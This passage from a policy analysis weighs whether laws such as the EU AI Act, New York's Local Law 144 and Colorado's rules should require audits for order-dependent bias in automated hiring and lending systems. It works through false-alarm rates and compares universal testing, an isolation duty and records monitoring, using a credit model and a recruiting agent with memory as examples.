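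Developers must also monitor each system throughout its lifetime, and the system must log events automatically. The Act doesn't specify a test for bias between groups or require anyone to analyse the logs for effects of order. The logs must generally be kept for at least six months, so an auditor who comes once a year may find half the records gone.

| Law | What it examines | Would it reveal a sequence effect? |
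|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Yearly totals | No, unless the auditor adds a test |
| Federal employment law | Totals and individual claims | Only if someone tests for it as evidence |
| Regulation B | Individual treatment and reasons | Unlikely |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Individual notices and reviews | Unlikely, though developers must disclose known limitations |
| California's employment rules | Whatever the employer chose to test | Only if the employer tested sequences |
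| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Design and continuing monitoring | Possibly, most clearly in systems that retrain |

### The case for a requirement

The totals that New York collects can balance even when particular people lose places, as 16 applicants did in the 1,000-applicant example. The audited system may also differ from the one that makes the decisions. A vendor can have a new copy of its agent audited before any recruiter has used it. A year later, the agent will have accumulated memories, and the audit did not test how they affect its choices.

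Complaints from rejected applicants can't fill this gap. An applicant could suspect a sequence effect only if she knew who came before her and what the system decided about them. None of the laws above gives her that information, and an employer would have good privacy reasons to withhold it. New York's reliance on complaints is therefore especially unsuited to finding sequence effects.

A requirement would also correct developers' incentive not to test. Where developers must disclose only the limitations they know about, as in Colorado, running a sequence test can create a disclosure duty and a legal risk that they would avoid by not testing. Few developers will test voluntarily under such a rule, and those that do put themselves at a disadvantage.

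The best argument against requiring sequence tests is that the evidence shows a sequence effect could exist, not that it is common. Nobody has yet shown a licensing pattern between groups in a working hiring or lending system. Totals can hide many other things, and a law can't require a test for each of them. An auditor with a fixed budget might do more good by testing for the effects of a résumé's wording and layout, both of which affected the result in Chen and Xiao's experiment.

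### The case against a requirement

Many systems keep no information from one applicant to the next, so testing them for sequence effects would be wasted effort. The psychological evidence gives little reason to expect moral licensing in the rest, since the larger replications found little or none of it. Sequence tests also need four times as many decisions as a test for a single gap of the same size.

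Testing every system would produce many false alarms. Suppose a regulator requires tests of 1,000 systems, of which 50 have a real effect. Each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm. The tests would find 40 of the 50 effects and raise about 48 false alarms among the other 950 systems, so more than half of the accusations would be wrong. Testing several histories for each system would make this worse.

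Another objection is that employers who measure how their systems treat each group, and then adjust scores by group to close a gap, may be accused of disparate treatment. The Office of Legal Counsel's main complaint about the EEOC's guidelines was that they push employers into decisions based on race.

Supporters of a requirement have good answers to many of these objections. A shrinking loan budget or a rule for balancing shortlists can change the gap between groups even if the moral credential effect isn't real. The usual remedies, such as giving every applicant a fresh context, also ignore group membership, so fixing a sequence effect doesn't require adjusting anyone's score.

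False alarms are manageable if the regulator requires a second, independent test before acting, or tests only systems that keep state. The table assumes that 200 of the 1,000 systems keep state, including all 50 with a real effect.

| Approach | Real effects found | False alarms | Share of findings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test all 1,000 systems once | 40 | 48 | 54% |
| Test all 1,000, then retest those that failed | 32 | 2 | 7% |
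| Test only the 200 that keep state, once | 40 | 8 | 16% |

Retesting removes almost all the false alarms but misses eight more of the real effects. Testing only the systems with state removes most of the false alarms and four-fifths of the work, and it misses no additional real effects as long as the regulator identifies those systems correctly. The supporters' answers are therefore stronger for a targeted requirement than for a universal one.

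### Three possible policies

A universal testing rule would require a sequence test for every automated hiring or lending system. It would be simple to state and hard to evade, because an operator could not avoid testing by claiming that its system has no memory.

Under an isolation duty, the operator would have to prove that no earlier applicant's file, score or decision can affect a later one. The evidence would include a list of everything the system keeps, logs of the full requests it sends to its model, and a replay of some files after different histories. An operator that couldn't prove isolation would have to run a sequence test on any remaining connections. Operators could often avoid that test by redesigning the system, and sending a separate request for each applicant may cost less than using a shared conversation.

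Under records monitoring, the operator would record its decisions in the order it made them, and an auditor would regularly check those records for changes in the gap, without running an experiment. This covers the system as people actually use it, but the auditor would find problems only after they had affected real applicants, and would have difficulty showing what caused them.

Monitoring also needs more decisions than most employers make. Suppose two groups are equal in size, the system selects half of each, and applicants arrive in random order. An employer would need about 4,200 decisions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point change in the gap after an accepted group B applicant. At 1,000 decisions a year, that would take more than four years.

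### A fixed credit-scoring model

A lender might buy a scoring model from a supplier. The model adds up points for one file at a time, and the lender's own software compares the total with a cut-off.

Requiring every audit to test sequences would waste most of the testing effort here, because the model always gives the same file the same score. A few replays would establish that as well as thousands of decisions would. An auditor who tested only the supplier's model could also miss a problem with the cut-off, which the lender sets.

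The isolation duty would direct the auditor to the cut-off. The supplier could easily show that its model keeps no information from one application to the next, but the lender would then have to show how it sets the cut-off. If the cut-off stays the same all month, the lender has proved isolation and the audit can move on to ordinary bias. If the cut-off rises as the money runs out, the lender fails the isolation test because one applicant's loan affects the next applicant's chances.

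Even then, the auditor could calculate the impact ratio without a statistical experiment by applying each cut-off to the same past applicants, as in the earlier example of a lender with a rising cut-off. This wouldn't settle whether the lender may keep such a rule, but the removal of the effects test from Regulation B has made a federal challenge less likely.

Records monitoring could reveal the same change, since group B's selection rate would fall towards the end of each month. But an auditor who saw only the decisions might attribute the fall to the model or to weaker applicants applying late. To rule out these explanations, she would need the cut-off for every decision, and she could then do the direct calculation instead.

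### A recruiting agent with memory

An agent that remembers each recruiter's past choices can't pass an isolation check while its memory is on, so both universal testing and the isolation duty would then require a controlled sequence test. Under the isolation duty, the employer could avoid that test by switching off or freezing the memory and proving isolation. Some employers would find the memory useful enough to keep it on and pay for the test.

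The agent's supplier would have to run most of that test, because an employer usually can't copy or reset the memory. The supplier could copy real memories from a sample of recruiters, change the earlier decisions in some of the copies, and have the agent judge the same matched applicants with each version. The test should include the agent's searches as well as its rankings, because in the experiments by Gharat and colleagues, the share of attention that men received varied most when the agent used memory to search for candidates.

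Monitoring records works especially poorly for searches, because a person the agent never finds isn't logged as a rejection. The records can therefore look fair even if the memory has kept most women out of the results. A single employer would also gather decisions so slowly that by the time it had enough, the supplier would probably have replaced the model, and the memory would have changed many times.

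A supplier could get enough decisions quickly by combining its customers' records. It would have to analyse each recruiter separately before combining the results, because mixing the decisions of recruiters who accept most candidates with those of recruiters who accept few would create a false pattern.

Monitoring is still worth adding to the isolation duty for this kind of system, because a test at launch goes out of date as the memory grows. Colorado requires developers to tell their customers about updates that are likely to change a system's outputs, and such a notice could trigger a new test. But the law defines an update as something like a patch, a release or a new version, so a memory that fills up over a year of ordinary use probably wouldn't require a notice. Regular checks of the records could show when the agent's behaviour has shifted enough to justify another controlled test.

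The isolation duty fits both systems best because it avoids a pointless experiment on the credit model and still catches the lender's cut-off and the agent's memory. Its weakness is that operators would judge their own systems. Many would claim isolation, some wrongly, and a regulator that found one problem where state auditors found 17 might accept most of those claims. The duty would work better if operators had to give an independent auditor enough access to repeat the replays, using histories the auditor chooses.
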